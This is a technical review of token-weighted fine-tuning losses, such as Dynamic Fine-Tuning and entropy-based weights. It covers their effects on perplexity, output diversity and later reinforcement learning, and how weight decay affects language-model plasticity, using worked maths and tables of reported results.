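Cross-entropy pushes hardest on the tokens the model least expected. Dynamic Fine-Tuning pushes hardest at 0.5 and almost ignores a token at 0.01.

Wu and colleagues justify the weight by rewriting cross-entropy as reinforcement learning, in which the reward for matching the example answer is divided by the answer's probability. They attribute unstable training to this factor, which has no upper limit. But Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Biomedical Knowledge using Balanced Fine-Tuning*, point out that the gradient on the scores stays bounded, as the table shows. This weakens the argument from instability, and the more important difference from cross-entropy is probably which tokens the model learns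 from.

### Why perplexity should rise

If token v has true probability p(v) in a context and the model predicts q(v), the expected value of the loss 1 − q(v) is 1 − Σ p(v) q(v). The sum is an average of the true probabilities, weighted by the model's predictions, so the expected loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the most likely token. If two tokens have true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, a model that predicts those probabilities has an expected loss of 0.48, and a model that assigns probability 1 to the first token has an expected loss of 0.40.

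Perplexity instead rises as the prediction becomes more certain, from 1.96 for the accurate prediction to 6.35 for a prediction of 0.99 and 0.01, and it is infinite for complete certainty. Fine-tuning in practice stops long before certainty, but every step pushes predictions toward it.

Wu and colleagues report no held-out perplexity, but they chart the probabilities their models gave to the training tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning mainly raised the lowest probabilities. Dynamic Fine-Tuning left more tokens with probabilities near zero or one, and those near zero were mostly punctuation and words such as "the" and "let". Such tokens make up much of any text, so perplexity on similar solutions very probably got worse. They also suggest that their loss improves calibration, but they don't measure it, and a model that minimises the loss by always giving one token a probability of one is about as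 badly calibrated as possible.

### Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting and entropy weights

The strength of the discount can vary. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Doesn’t Always Hurt General Capabilities*, propose Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting, which uses the weight

w = q(v)^(1/τ)

with a small floor so that no token drops out completely. According to *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026), τ is the median of the average losses of the sequences in the batch. At τ = 1 the weight is the same as in Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The better the model already predicts the batch, the smaller τ is and the stronger the discount.

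Weighting the log loss by q(v)^a, with a stop-gradient on the weight, gives the same gradient as the loss (1 − q(v)^a)/a. For a between 0 and 1, the minimiser is proportional to p(v)^(1/(1 − a)). At a = 0.5, true probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31, and perplexity rises only from 1.96 to 2.00. Changing the temperature would undo this distortion exactly. When a is 1 or more, the minimiser puts all the probability on one token, and no temperature can recover the probabilities of the others.

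Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning uses the spread of the prediction instead. Its weight is the entropy over the model's K most probable tokens divided by ln K, which lies between 0 and 1. These are the weights in three invented cases, with K = 20:

| Prediction | Probability of the next token | Dynamic Fine-Tuning | Token-Adaptive, τ = 0.5 (no floor) | Entropy weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident and right | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.04 |
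| Confident and wrong | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| Even split over 20 tokens | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1.00 |

All three methods give almost no weight to a confident mistake, on the assumption that the example conflicts with something the model has already learned. They differ in the last row, where the model is uncertain about the next token. The entropy weight treats that case much as MiLe Loss does, and if an implementation holds the weight constant, the true distribution remains the minimiser. An entropy weight can therefore emphasise uncertain positions and discount confident mistakes at the same time, which removes part of the contradiction between pretraining and fine-tuning.

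Lin, Wang and colleagues designed their weights mainly to stop fine-tuning on one domain from damaging a model's general abilities. *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* also reports that a simpler change, using a smaller learning rate, substantially reduces the damage, with comparable performance in the target domain.

### Gains in mathematics and code

Wu and colleagues fine-tuned five base models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions from NuminaMath-CoT. These are average accuracies over five mathematics benchmarks:

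| Model | Before | Cross-entropy | Dynamic Fine-Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 1.19 | 3.24 | 4.65 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.00 | 6.33 | 11.02 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.64 | 9.82 | 18.15 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.92 | 18.01 | 31.58 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.25 | 23.62 | 37.15 |

Ordinary fine-tuning made the models worse on some of the harder tests. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 15.88% to 12.63% on OlympiadBench, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning raised it to 27.08%. Dynamic Fine-Tuning also did better at all four learning rates Wu and colleagues tried, so a badly chosen learning rate doesn't seem to explain the gap. Data quality explains some of it. After three passes over OpenR1-Math, a cleaner set of solutions, the 1.5B model reached 29.16% with cross-entropy and 38.19% with Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which reduced the gap from 13.6 points to 9.0.

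The gains in code were smaller. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B solved 62.2% of the HumanEval programming problems before fine-tuning, 54.9% after ordinary fine-tuning and 67.7% after Dynamic Fine-Tuning.

The way Wu and colleagues scored the mathematics tests favours sharp predictions. They sampled 16 answers to each question at a temperature of 1 and averaged the results, so drawing unlikely tokens lowers a model's score. If each token of a 300-token solution has a 0.5% chance of derailing it, 22% of solutions stay on track. Reducing that chance to 0.1% raises the share to 74%. A loss that sharpens predictions could therefore raise accuracy a lot without teaching the model any mathematics. Testing all the models at a low temperature would show how much of the gain comes from sharper predictions.

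There is some evidence that sharpening matters. In *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with ordinary cross-entropy and then froze the learned weights. They added small gates that control how strongly each part of the fine-tuning update acts on each token, and trained the gates only to lower the entropy of the predictions, without using correct answers as targets. On three base models, this method scored 5.0, 6.1 and 1.9 points higher in mathematics than Dynamic Fine-Tuning. The gates can do more than sharpen predictions, so the evidence isn't conclusive, but it suggests that ordinary cross-entropy had taught the models more than their sampled answers showed.

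### How much the model already knows

Dynamic Fine-Tuning can also reduce accuracy. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 31.24% to 36.62%, while Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered it to 30.14%. Wu and colleagues explain that weighting by confidence reinforces the model's existing predictions, which helps little when the model has to learn new facts.

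Li, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, turn this explanation into a general rule. They measure a model's prior knowledge of a domain by the average probability it gives to the training tokens before fine-tuning. Where that probability is high, discounting unlikely tokens should help, because the few surprising tokens are mostly noise. Where it is low, the surprising tokens are what the model needs to learn. They compared cross-entropy with the loss 1 − q(v) in three domains, the last of which consists of puzzles with words drawn in typed characters:

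| Domain | Mean probability before training | Model | Cross-entropy | 1 − q(v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.76 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.49 | 10.56 |
| | 0.81 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.67 | 36.51 |
| Medicine | about 0.50 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47.23 | 45.89 |
| | | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 33.56 | 33.83 |
| Drawn words | about 0.01 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1.34 | 0.00 |
| | | Qwen2.5-7B | 35.20 | 0.00 |

The zeros occur because the loss 1 − q(v) gives a token with probability 0.01 only a hundredth of the gradient that cross-entropy does, so the model hardly begins to learn. In the puzzle domain, cross-entropy produced a higher average probability on the training tokens, although the loss 1 − q(v) directly maximises that average. In mathematics, the loss 1 − q(v) gave the higher average, as expected, but perplexity cannot be inferred from this result.

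The rule also fits the difference between pretraining and fine-tuning. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens gives each token a probability of about 0.00002, so Dynamic Fine-Tuning would shrink its gradients by a factor of about 50,000. Li, Qiu and colleagues suggest that discounting might be useful late in pretraining, when the model is already good and the web text is noisy.

They found the same pattern when they changed only the model. In general instruction tuning, a judge preferred the cross-entropy version of a 3B model but the 1 − q(v) version of a 14B model. In mathematics, the advantage of 1 − q(v) grew as model size increased from 3B to 32B parameters.

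In mathematics, dropping every token with a probability below 0.2 and using ordinary cross-entropy on the rest worked about as well as 1 − q(v). The exact shape of the loss therefore matters less than ignoring unlikely tokens. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did best when it trained only on the 10% of tokens to which it had given the highest probability before fine-tuning. Those tokens can hardly have taught it much new mathematics, so the training probably brought out an ability it already had, or made its sampling more reliable.

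*Beyond Log Likelihood* also contains a narrow theorem that supports the rule. The theorem covers only the first instant of training, assumes that a weak model predicts all tokens with equal probability, and measures success by the chance that a sampled token is correct, which is q(v) itself.

### Scattered and clustered surprises in biomedical text

Tang and colleagues compared the losses using the same 48,503 training examples, optimiser and schedule. In their main test, VCWorld, a model predicts whether a drug makes a gene in a cancer cell more active, less active or neither. A 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.40 before fine-tuning, 0.56 after ordinary cross-entropy fine-tuning and 0.49 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. Across three training seeds, the best Dynamic Fine-Tuning run (0.508) scored below the worst cross-entropy run (0.541).

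The losses ranked differently on MMLU and its Chinese counterpart CMMLU, which test general knowledge. Dynamic Fine-Tuning preserved more of the original model's ability than any other loss in the comparison, including ordinary fine-tuning. If a loss changes the model less on surprising text, the model should forget less but also learn less, so the better loss depends on whether the benchmark tests the new material or what the model already knew.

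Tang and colleagues found two kinds of unlikely tokens within single documents, a difference that an average probability for a whole domain hides. Some stand alone in text that the model otherwise predicts well, and are often one of several interchangeable wordings, while others come in long runs. In 97 articles annotated by experts, 63.8% of the unlikely tokens in long runs belonged to a marked biomedical concept, compared with 11.2% of the isolated ones.

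To find out whether this matters for training, Tang and colleagues gave some tokens their full weight and left the others with the weight from Dynamic Fine-Tuning:

| Tokens with full weight | VCWorld accuracy |
|---|---|
| All (ordinary cross-entropy) | 0.562 |
| Passages with scattered unlikely tokens | 0.508 |
| Passages with long runs of unlikely tokens | 0.674 |
| The same number of tokens chosen at random | 0.571 |

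Their own method, Balanced Fine-Tuning, weights each token by its probability divided by the average probability in a window of about 256 tokens around it, capped at 1. A token at 0.10 gets a weight of about 0.11 if its neighbours average 0.87, but 0.50 if they average 0.20. Combined with extra weight for examples that contain a difficult passage, this weighting raised the VCWorld score to 0.70.

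Two other results in the same comparison are hard to explain with a simple rule about prior knowledge. ProFit, which drops tokens below a probability threshold, scored 0.618. Anchored fine-tuning, which combines Dynamic Fine-Tuning's token weights with a penalty for moving away from the original model, scored 0.607. Both methods give unlikely tokens less weight, but both beat ordinary cross-entropy on a task where Dynamic Fine-Tuning scored below it.

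### Weights that reinforce themselves

The success of the anchored version suggests that part of the problem is that Dynamic Fine-Tuning computes token weights from the model being trained. A token the model already favours gets a larger weight, which raises its probability and then its weight again. Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) tracked this on held-out medical answers in *PriFT*. The tokens favoured at the start soon had probabilities close to 1, while the median probability of the least favoured fifth fell towards zero.

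This is the most direct evidence that perplexity gets worse. If the median probability in that fifth of tokens fell to 0.001, a tenth of all tokens would have a loss of at least 6.9 nats and would contribute at least 0.69 nats to the mean loss.

Wang and colleagues then computed the weights from a frozen copy of the original model. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 10,000 medical exam questions and averaged its accuracy over three medical tests. The model scored 31.40% before fine-tuning and 33.37% after ordinary fine-tuning:

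| Tokens in the loss | Chosen by the model in training | Chosen by the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest half | 27.32 | 30.59 |
| Least likely half | 33.78 | 35.68 |
| Half with the highest entropy | 31.04 | 33.91 |
| Half with the lowest entropy | 24.27 | 27.37 |

Using the original model's probabilities gave the better result in every row. Training on the most likely half of the tokens left the model worse than no training, the reverse of what Li, Qiu and colleagues found in mathematics. This fits their rule, since a general model from 2023 had probably learned little medicine. But weighting every token by its probability under the original model gave the best result, 35.81%, so giving unlikely tokens less weight can help even in medicine if the weights stay fixed.

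Fixed weights also raise perplexity less. The loss is minimised when the model's probabilities are proportional to the original model's probabilities times the true ones. If the original model is accurate, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 become 0.69 and 0.31, and training doesn't push them further towards 1 and 0. Switching from moving to fixed weights raised the share of maths problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in 16 attempts by 14.8 percentage points. A model that gives almost no probability to alternative steps rarely tries them, even with extra attempts.

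Even frozen loss weights can't correct a harmful example. Li, He and colleagues show that a weight of zero or more can change how strongly training pushes the model towards the example's token, but can't reverse the direction. A low probability also doesn't distinguish new information from a mistake.

### The best start for reinforcement learning

Developers often follow supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, so a model's score right after fine-tuning may not be the one that matters. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on logic puzzles with a range of losses, including Token-Adaptive Loss Reweighting and the family from *Beyond Log Likelihood*. They then trained every model the same way with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces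 the better ones.

The ranking changed considerably. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, cross-entropy restricted to high-probability tokens gave the best fine-tuned model and the worst model after reinforcement learning.

Lost variety is a plausible reason. If a correct solution needs a step that the model gives a probability of 0.2, at least one of eight samples will include it 83% of the time. If the probability is 0.001, this falls to 0.8%, and reinforcement learning has almost no correct solutions to reward. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, also warns that aggressive token weights can destroy the exploration that reinforcement learning needs. Such a loss of probability would raise perplexity, but it can improve an average over single answers.

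Zhang and colleagues propose a weight that looks ahead. Each token's weight depends on how probable the rest of the example answer is under the model in training, relative to the model that wrote it. A token counts for less if it leads to a continuation that the trained model would never produce itself. These are average accuracies in mathematics after reinforcement learning, for Qwen3 base models:

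| Fine-tuning loss | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 9% | 23% | 39% | 36% |
| Weighted by the token's own ratio | 10% | 18% | 38% | 30% |
| Weighted by the rest of the answer | 12% | 26% | 44% | 41% |

Before reinforcement learning, the look-ahead version was sometimes no better than ordinary fine-tuning. It scored higher than Dynamic Fine-Tuning on three mathematics competitions and on the puzzles.

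Reinforcement learning doesn't always change the order of the fine-tuned models. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, GRPO raised the VCWorld score from 0.70 to 0.74 after Balanced Fine-Tuning, but lowered it from 0.56 to 0.49 after cross-entropy and from 0.49 to 0.42 after Dynamic Fine-Tuning. They tried nine combinations of GRPO settings, but none brought either of the lower-scoring models back to its score before GRPO.

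## Reward-shaped next-token prediction: judging a base model after reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can change the ranking of fine-tuned models, and it may change the ranking of base models too. In *Diversity or Precision?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) varied the pretraining loss and then trained the resulting models with reinforcement learning on mathematics. Perplexity ended at nearly the same level under every version of the loss, but accuracy after reinforcement learning ranged from 32.4% to 36.1% at the largest model size.

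### Cross-entropy as a one-step reward

In reinforcement learning, a model produces something and receives a reward, and training raises the log-probability of what it produced in proportion to that reward. Wu and colleagues treat the choice of a single next token as a complete episode of this kind. The average update is then

Σ q(a) r(a) ∇ ln q(a)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary, q(a) is the model's probability for token a, r(a) is the reward for choosing it, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. If the right token earns 1/q and every other token earns 0, only one term remains. Its probability cancels the reward and leaves ∇ ln q for the right token, which is the ordinary cross-entropy update. A model that gives the right token a probability of 0.2 would choose it one time in five, and a reward of 5 exactly makes up for that. Wrong tokens receive no penalty,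 but they lose probability because the total must stay at 1. (Dynamic Fine-Tuning starts from the same identity and replaces the reward 1/q with 1.)

The reshaped reward for the right token is

(1/q)^((1 − q)^β)

with a stop-gradient. Setting β = 0 gives cross-entropy. Multiplying the reward by q gives the equivalent token weight. For a right token with a probability of 0.2:

| β | Reward | Token weight |
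|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 5.48 | 1.10 |
| 0 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 4.22 | 0.84 |

A negative β has only a mild effect, although Wu and colleagues describe it as aggressively concentrating probability on the right token. For every token, the weight stays between 1 and 1.14 at β = −0.25 and between 0.81 and 1 at β = 0.5. It changes most for tokens of middling probability and hardly at all for very likely or very unlikely ones.

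Suppose one token has a true probability of 0.5 and 100 others have 0.005 each. At β = −0.25, the minimiser gives the first token 0.53, which lowers the entropy of the prediction by 5% and raises perplexity by 0.2%. At β = 0.5, the minimiser gives that token 0.45, which raises entropy by 7% and perplexity by 0.5%. As with MiLe Loss, a small distortion changes entropy far more than cross-entropy, so a developer can make a model noticeably more or less confident while barely raising perplexity.

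Two further versions keep β at 0 and reward or penalise wrong tokens. One gives a reward of −0.1 to every wrong token outside the model's 100 most probable. This is the same as adding a tenth of those tokens' total probability to the loss, so if they hold 3% of the probability, the loss rises by 0.003 nats. The other gives +0.1 to wrong tokens inside the top 100, which keeps some probability on plausible alternatives.

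### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues trained ordinary ("dense") models of 1 and 4 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models of 5, 10 and 20 billion, which use only 0.3 to 1 billion parameters per token. They pretrained the models on 500 billion tokens. They then trained the 4B, 10B and 20B models on 100 billion tokens with much more reasoning material, a stage called mid-training, followed by 1,000 steps of GRPO on mathematics problems.

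They judged the base models on 19 benchmarks and the final models on six mathematics tests, with 128 sampled answers per problem. For the mathematics and coding benchmarks, and again after reinforcement learning, they report pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 answers is correct. If c of m sampled answers are correct, the estimate of pass@k is

1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from m. One correct answer in 128 gives a pass@64 of 50%, and two give 75%.

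| Model | β | Benchmarks after pretraining | Benchmarks after mid-training | Mean accuracy after RL | Pass@64 after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | −0.25 | 43.11 | 52.76 | 21.34 | 50.43 |
| | 0 | 42.62 | 52.75 | 20.49 | 50.99 |
| | 0.5 | 42.44 | 52.23 | 21.37 | 50.09 |
| 10B | −0.25 | 44.89 | 51.13 | 16.18 | 50.75 |
| | 0 | 44.11 | 50.85 | 14.37 | 47.52 |
| | 0.5 | 44.52 | 50.60 | 14.49 | 49.59 |
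| 20B | −0.25 | 50.27 | 60.36 | 36.06 | 67.54 |
| | 0 | 49.80 | 59.53 | 34.79 | 65.55 |
| | 0.5 | 49.99 | 59.38 | 32.41 | 68.03 |

The models trained with β = −0.25 had the highest benchmark average at all three sizes, though the 4B model tied with cross-entropy after mid-training. After reinforcement learning, they beat cross-entropy on mean accuracy at every size, by 0.9 to 1.8 points. The pass@64 results are less clear, since cross-entropy was best at 4B and β = 0.5 was best at 20B despite having the lowest mean accuracy there.

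Differences of two points in pass@64 are probably noise. Two of the six tests have only 30 problems, so a single problem can move the average by more than half a point. At step 900, the 20B model with β = −0.25 was behind cross-entropy on pass@64 (65.35 against 65.48), and 100 steps later it was two points ahead. Its lead in mean accuracy was steadier, at 1.0 to 1.7 points from step 400 onwards. Wu and colleagues report no spread between training seeds, and several rows of their tables are copies of another model's results, so the smallest differences are unreliable.

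The paper reports perplexity only in charts and describes the final values as comparable. Unlike data pruning or top-K distillation, this loss caused no clear rise in perplexity, but models with similar perplexity later performed differently.

Benchmark averages did not always distinguish the models either. After mid-training, the 20B model with rewards for plausible wrong tokens averaged 60.29, while the one with a penalty on the tail averaged 59.53, level with cross-entropy. After reinforcement learning, the first model's mean accuracy was 34.13 and the second's was 36.02. Early reinforcement learning results were also misleading. The 20B model with β = −0.25 was two points behind cross-entropy after 100 steps and took the lead only between steps 300 and 400.

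### Which answers a model will sample

Reinforcement learning trains a model on whole answers that it writes itself, so small differences in loss per token add up. A difference of 0.003 nats per token comes to 3 nats over a 1,000-token solution, which makes the solution about 20 times more or less probable.

GRPO learns nothing from a problem if the sampled answers all succeed or all fail. With groups of eight, a problem that the model solves 2% of the time produces a group with both correct and incorrect answers only 15% of the time. Aphale and Liu (2026) calculate in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* that more than half of the groups contain no correct answer once the success rate falls below 8.3%.

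Average accuracy can hide this. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, compare two imaginary models on two problems. One always solves the first problem and never the second, while the other solves each problem 10% of the time:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 50% | 10% |
| Pass@64 | 50% | 99.9% |
| Mixed groups of eight | 0% | 57% |

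The first model looks much better on a test with one attempt per problem, but reinforcement learning could not improve it. The second model has the lower cross-entropy in this example, since a correct answer with zero probability has infinite loss. So perplexity can be the better guide when a model may be overconfident.

### Coverage

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, define a measure of what a base model can produce with repeated sampling. Let D(y) be the probability of a whole answer y in the data, and Q(y) its probability under the model. The coverage profile at N is the share of answers, drawn from the data, for which

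D(y) / Q(y) ≥ N

The coverage profile measures the share of answers that the model makes at least N times too rare, so a lower value is better. Best-of-N sampling draws N answers and keeps the best. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is necessary and sufficient for best-of-N sampling to work, assuming the data contain good answers reasonably often.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, the part of cross-entropy that a model can reduce, is the average of ln [D(y)/Q(y)]. The coverage profile describes the upper tail of that log ratio, so the two can rank models differently. Suppose model A makes every answer 7.4 times too rare, for a divergence of 2 nats. Model B is exactly right on four of five problems but makes the answers to the fifth about 3,000 times too rare, for an average divergence of 1.6 nats. Model B therefore has the lower cross-entropy.

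If the correct answer to each problem has a probability of 0.5 in the data, model A finds it within 64 samples 99% of the time, but on one in five problems, model B finds it only 1% of the time.

A low divergence guarantees some coverage, because the profile at N is at most the divergence divided by (ln N − 1). But this bound uses the divergence for the whole answer. At 0.01 nats per token, a 1,000-token answer has a divergence of 10 nats. With N = 1,000, the bound is then about 1.7, which is useless because the profile is a share and can't exceed 1.

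*The Coverage Principle* nevertheless largely defends next-token training. Its main theorem shows that maximising likelihood tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy as data increases, without getting worse for longer answers. The paper instead criticises how developers choose between finished models. In an artificial graph-reasoning task, the divergence fell throughout training while coverage sometimes deteriorated, and coverage predicted pass@N better when N was large. A tournament that compared checkpoints with each other also selected better ones than choosing by lowest divergence did.

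Coverage is hard to use directly because nobody knows the true probability of a whole answer in ordinary text. Distillation is an exception, since that probability can be computed from the teacher model. For other cases, Chen, Huang and colleagues suggest measurable substitutes.

### Overconfidence from repeated fine-tuning

The success of β = −0.25 seems to conflict with evidence that confidence is harmful when a model gets many attempts. Chen, Raventós and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B with cross-entropy on 12,000 competition problems, training it to give the answer without any reasoning:

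| Passes over the data | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 | Pass@4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Accuracy on a single attempt kept rising, while pass@256 fell by more than 20 points. The model had come to assign very high probability to its first choice, which was usually wrong, so extra attempts mostly repeated the same mistake.

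They propose a loss that directly targets the chance of producing the right answer at least once in N attempts:

−ln [1 − (1 − q)^N]

where q is the probability of the whole correct answer. At N = 1 this is cross-entropy. At N = 256, an answer with a probability of 0.001 gets 88% of the gradient it would get from cross-entropy, while one at 0.02 gets only 3%. Training therefore nearly stops pushing on an answer once 256 samples are likely to include it. No single N was best for every number of attempts, and the best results came from training with an N close to the number allowed in the test.

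The effect was smaller when the model learned to write out its reasoning. After five training passes, cross-entropy scored 9.9% on pass@1 and 60.9% on pass@64, compared with 7.8% and 64.3% for an approximate version of the new loss. Cross-entropy's pass@64 had peaked at 61.7% after three passes, so the two extra passes lowered it only slightly.

Aphale and Liu connect this kind of overconfidence to reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned two coding models for different lengths of time on 5,000 problems with written reasoning, then gave every version the same 400 steps of GRPO. These are averages over three seeds:

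| Model | Passes | Entropy before RL (nats) | Pass@1 before RL | Best pass@10 during RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| | 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 1.0 | 0.399 | 35.1% | 86.1% |
| | 5.8 | 0.185 | 41.3% | 88.8% |

The Qwen version with the highest accuracy before reinforcement learning was the worst starting point for it. In one run, its success rate had fallen to 2% by step 200, well below the 8.3% threshold. DeepSeek began far above the threshold, and longer fine-tuning did not harm it. Neither label smoothing nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model fixed the overtrained Qwen version.

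In a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem, the two Qwen versions scored much closer together after reinforcement learning, at 59.7% and 55.3% on pass@10. Every Qwen version also scored lower on pass@10 than it had before reinforcement learning. The ranking still reversed, but the drop from 80.6% to 48.1% probably exaggerates the reversal.

### Why confidence helped in one case and hurt in others

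The experiments make models confident in very different ways. With β = −0.25, the loss changes token weights by at most 14% while the model trains on hundreds of billions of tokens of varied text. The fine-tuning experiments repeat a few thousand examples several times, so a model can become certain by memorising them. Moving a little probability from the tail to good continuations may leave all the useful alternatives available, whereas memorising can nearly remove them.

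Sampling settings may also matter. Wu and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1 during reinforcement learning, which favours sharp predictions, as it did in the tests of Dynamic Fine-Tuning. This would also explain why the penalty on the tail worked about as well as β = −0.25. They found that the high-entropy models lost their variety. At β = 0.5, entropy collapsed early in reinforcement learning and the solutions became much shorter.

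The number of attempts also differs, since overconfidence did the most harm at 256 or more and Wu and colleagues stopped at 64. Their 20B results after reinforcement learning suggest the same trade-off, as the model with β = 0.5 had the lowest mean accuracy but the highest pass@64. That model's advantage might be clearer with thousands of attempts.

Fine-tuning may cause much of the lost variety. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints from that run. On GSM8K, reinforcement learning applied directly to a base model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first fine-tuned on one solution per problem, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32. Wu and colleagues describe no separate fine-tuning stage between mid-training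 and reinforcement learning, so their sharper models may have avoided this loss of variety.

### Predicting the result without running it

Measuring a base model's pass@k takes little compute and gives an estimate of how the model will do after reinforcement learning. Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning generally had a higher pass@k afterwards. They also found that, on harder problems, a 4B model gained no more from reinforcement learning than the 1B model, whereas adding 10 billion math-rich tokens to the 1B model's pretraining increased its gain substantially.

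Held-out loss can still help predict how a model will perform after further training. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that repeated fine-tuning kept improving accuracy while loss on held-out examples rose. This loss correlated strongly with how much a model then gained from reinforcement learning. The paper also recommends pass@k at large k as a predictor. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), pretraining loss predicted pass@k after fine-tuning well across 36 runs, especially at larger k.

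Those 36 runs include models of different sizes, whose losses differ a good deal. Ranking models of the same size with nearly equal perplexity, like the ones Wu and colleagues compared, is much harder, and a fit across sizes doesn't show that loss could do it. Perplexity also doesn't measure how readily a model's parameters adapt to further training, which depends partly on the optimiser settings.

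## Weight decay, learning-rate schedules and optimisers that do better at equal or higher loss

Optimiser settings can produce a mismatch between loss and downstream performance without any change to the loss function or the training text. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained small models that made nearly identical predictions but performed differently on later tasks. More recent work on larger models found that stronger weight decay or a constant learning rate can give a base model worse perplexity but a better score after fine-tuning.

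### The same predictions from different parameters

Liu and colleagues needed text whose true probabilities they knew, so they generated it. One corpus came from a random grammar, one from a chain of hidden states that each emit a token, and one from OPT, an existing language model, limited to 2,000 common tokens. Their models filled in a masked token instead of predicting the next one. Because the true probabilities were known, they could train until the loss was close to the entropy of the text, where the models have almost the same perplexity.

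They found three ways to get different downstream accuracy at this same loss:

- They continued training after the loss had converged, and accuracy kept rising.
- They trained larger networks, which did better than smaller ones with almost the same loss.
- They added a second objective, designed to spoil the model for later tasks without raising the pretraining loss. Ordinary training gave the better model.

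The downstream tasks were classification problems, such as identifying a hidden symbol in a sentence's parse tree. The differences remained when Liu and colleagues froze the model and trained only a linear classifier on its internal representations. Such a classifier did better with a trained model's representations than with the true probabilities. Many different sets of parameters give the same outputs, and therefore the same perplexity, but fine-tuning starts from the parameters, so its results can differ.

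### Flatness

Among models with equal loss, Liu and colleagues found that the flatter ones did better. A model is flat if small changes to its parameters barely raise its loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. The usual measure of sharpness is the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of the loss's second derivatives with respect to each parameter. Adding independent random noise with variance s² to every parameter raises the expected loss by about

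½ × s² × trace

so a model with three times the trace loses three times as much from the same small disturbance. Fine-tuning also moves the parameters, and a flat model should keep more of its earlier abilities when that happens.

Liu and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent drifts towards flatter minima once the loss is as low as it can go. This might explain why training beyond convergence helped, although their experiments used AdamW instead.

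The trace can also differ between parameter settings that compute the same function. Suppose a model multiplies two parameters, a and b, and has a loss of ½(ab − 1)². The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give an output of 1 and a loss of zero. At these points the trace is a² + b², which is 2 for the first setting and about 100 for the second.

### Stronger weight decay

At each step, AdamW shrinks every weight by a small fraction, equal to the learning rate times a constant λ. This is weight decay, and λ = 0.1 is the common default. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained models with values from 0 to 10 and then fine-tuned them on 12 tasks. The last column shows the value with the best average on six sets of reasoning problems:

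| Model | Training tokens per parameter | Best λ for validation loss | Best λ after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 0.5B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 1B | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2 4B | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2 1B | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The tie at 4B means little, because Han and colleagues tried only 0, 0.1 and 1.0 there. In the four shorter runs, some increase over the default improved validation loss too, so part of the benefit was simply better pretraining. The conflict is clearest in the long run:

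| λ | Validation loss | Change in perplexity | Benchmark accuracy before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6088 | | 61% |
| 0.3 | 2.6208 | +1.2% | 60% |
| 1.0 | 2.7064 | +10.3% | 56% |

After fine-tuning, both models with stronger decay did noticeably better than the default, and λ = 0.3 did best. Han and colleagues show these scores only in charts. Choosing a base model by ordinary benchmarks or by perplexity would have meant choosing the wrong one here. The default model came from an earlier project, while Han and colleagues trained the others, so the runs may differ in more than weight decay.

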